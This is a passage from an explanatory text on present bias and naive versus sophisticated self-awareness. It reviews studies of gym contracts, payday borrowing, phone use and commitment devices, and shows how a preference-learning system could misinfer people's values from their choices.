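DellaVigna and Malmendier's β of 0.7 fits the delays, but they didn't estimate it separately from β̂. They also point out that people who overestimate their future efficiency would behave the same way. They still warn against inferring preferences from the contracts people choose. An analyst who assumed that members had accurate expectations would have concluded that they went at least twice a week.

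Another method uses money to measure people's forecasts. Cerrone and Lades describe how Acland and Levy (2015) asked people what they would pay for a coupon that pays out each time they go to the gym. If a coupon pays $2 a visit and someone values it at $20, they seem to expect about ten visits. But a sophisticated person might pay more than they expect to collect, because the coupon would also get them to go more often. A learner that didn't account for this would overestimate how many visits the person expected.

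### Borrowers, phone users and patients

Payday borrowers seem to be more self-aware. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman asked a lender's customers how likely they were to borrow again. The least experienced quarter underestimated the likelihood, but the other three quarters were right on average. Borrowers would also pay extra for a reward for staying out of debt, which implies that they expected to be tempted to borrow. A learner that assumed they were naive would have to attribute the extra payment to a dislike of having credit available.

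Experience doesn't always make people this accurate. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems with phones and social media, even though most of them used these every day. Borrowers may learn more because each new loan is a distinct event that contradicts an earlier forecast, whereas a few extra minutes of scrolling are easy to miss.

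The mammogram estimates in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2015) can't establish how self-aware the women were, because the paper's identification proof is flawed.

### When a change of mind isn't a bias

Many studies of present bias look for preference reversals. In Read and van Leeuwen (1998), for example, about half of participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about a fifth did when they got a surprise chance to choose again.

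*Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that people with no present bias can produce such data. Suppose that on 80% of days someone likes the unhealthy snack better by 1, and on the other 20% they feel overfull and like the healthy one better by 5. A week ahead, they don't know which kind of day it will be, so they choose the healthy snack, which is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 on average. On the day, they switch to the unhealthy snack 80% of the time, because it is then the better choice for them.

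A learner that considered only present-biased planners would infer that the person kept giving in to temptation. An assistant might then restrict them to the healthy snack, which is worth 0.2 more on average than always having the unhealthy one. Choosing freely on the day is worth 1 more than always having the unhealthy one, so the restriction would lower their reward by 0.8.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that, under fairly common assumptions about preferences, we can rule out this kind of explanation only if the person prefers one option in advance and then prefers the other *every* time the moment arrives. This pattern is rare in real data.

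The experiments on unpleasant work provide stronger evidence because they measure how much money, paid weeks later, people want for doing more work. A bad day can make work more unpleasant without changing how much someone values that money. Strack and Taubinsky therefore think it is plausible that such experiments can measure present bias.

### Does wanting commitment reveal self-awareness?

Demand for commitment seems like a direct test of self-awareness, since people who expect no bias have no reason to pay to remove an option. Strack and Taubinsky agree that, in theory, paying for commitment rules out consistent preferences, even when a preference reversal doesn't. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) found considerably more present bias in choices about work than about money, and participants with more bias about work were more likely to want commitment.

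In most experiments, only a minority of people take up commitments, and they rarely pay much for them. Laibson shows in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that a sophisticated person can have good reasons to decline, so low take-up doesn't establish that most people are naive.

In Laibson's model, a person has to do a task whose effort varies unpredictably from day to day, and each day of delay has a cost. The day before they can start, they may commit to doing the task on the first day. Committing prevents procrastination but also keeps them from waiting for an easy day. The table shows the expected total cost with a β of 0.7, an average effort of $20 and a delay cost of $5 a day, if every level of effort in the range is equally likely.

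| Effort on any given day | Commits | Stays free, sophisticated | Stays free, as expected with β̂ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | $20 | $15.97 | $15.23 |
| $10 to $30 | $20 | $21.18 | $19.62 |

Even the sophisticated person declines in the first row, which is Laibson's main example. Someone with no present bias would have an expected cost of $15, so the bias costs the sophisticated person less than $1, while giving up flexibility would cost them about $4.

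In the second row, effort varies less, so flexibility is worth less. The sophisticated person now accepts a free commitment, but it saves them only $1.18, so a small fee would deter them. The partially naive person declines even a free one because they expect to pay $19.62 without it, although with their true β of 0.7 they will pay about $22.45. Laibson finds that a price of $5, including the trouble of setting up the contract, makes commitment unattractive in nearly all versions of the task.

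So a learner that took refusal as a sign of naivety would misclassify many sophisticated people. It can also misjudge people who accept. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer, Stehr, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2022) offered gym members some contracts that penalised them for going too rarely and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of the people who took the first kind also took the second. It's hard to see how present bias could make someone want both. Some participants probably misunderstood the offers or chose almost at random.

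Carrera and colleagues also found that making people more aware of their bias reduced demand for commitment. This is odd if demand measures self-awareness, but partial naivety can explain it.

The earlier gym member, with a β of 0.5 and a β̂ of 0.52, expects exercising to be worth −0.4 to them on the day, but it is actually worth −1. If the gym offers a membership for 1 with an immediate penalty of 0.5 for skipping the workout, they sign up because they expect the penalty to be just enough to make them go. On the day, they would rather pay the 0.5 than exercise, so they lose 1.5 in total. If someone had told them their true β, they would have turned the contract down.

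*Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health* (Bai, Handel, Miguel and Rao, 2021) reports a similar result among people with high blood pressure in rural India. Many patients paid for contracts meant to get them to see a doctor, then missed the visit and lost their money. They knew they needed some commitment but overestimated how well it would work. A learner that assumed they were fully sophisticated would have to infer that they had wanted to pay for a visit they knew they would miss, while one that assumed they were fully naive couldn't explain why they had bought the contract.

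### One assumption for everyone

Self-awareness varies between people as well as between studies. Among the gym members, those who overpaid most per visit also tended to wait longest before cancelling, as we would expect if some were more naive than others. In the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, 59 of 77 people correctly predicted whether they would do less or more work when the work was immediate. The correlation between people's β and β̂ for work was 0.77 in that experiment, but 0.24 to 0.28 in Augenblick and Rabin's.

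Some of this variation is noise. Strack and Taubinsky report that stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation in how they revise their plans. A learner that estimated someone's β̂ from a few revisions could mistake the effect of a temporary mood for a stable trait.

How much present bias people expect in themselves in one domain is also a weak predictor of how much they expect in another. Cerrone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between people's actual present bias about work and about money, but only 0.30 between the biases they expected in the two domains.

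If a learner must use one fixed assumption, assuming naivety gives smaller errors than assuming sophistication in several of the earlier examples, even for people as self-aware as those in the newest experiment. Suppose β is 0.7 and β̂ is 0.8, so the person foresees two thirds of their bias. For the workout passes, assuming sophistication makes the inferred benefit 3.6% too high, and assuming naivety makes it 2% too low.

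The difference is much larger for the thirty-day chore, which takes an effort of 10 and has a fee of 1 a day. This person tolerates a delay of four days but expects their future selves to tolerate only two. Each day they therefore expect to do the chore within three days, and they keep waiting until the deadline, exactly as a fully naive person would. A learner that assumes sophistication infers a daily cost at least seven times too low, while the true cost is consistent with the naive model.

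Naivety is a worse explanation when the same person avoids a temptation. Suppose going to the vegetarian café is worth 10 by the direct route and 9 by a detour. The direct route passes a doughnut shop, and at its door the café will feel worth 7, but the person expects it to feel worth 8. If the doughnut is worth 7.5, they expect to walk past but end up eating it. If it is worth 8.5, they expect to give in, so they take the detour.

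A learner that assumes sophistication wrongly infers from the first walk that the doughnut is worth at least 9, because a person who knew they would eat it would otherwise have taken the detour. A learner that assumes naivety gets the second walk wrong, as it did with Beth's detour. A learner would need to assume a β̂ between 0.75 and 0.85 to explain both walks with the true rewards.
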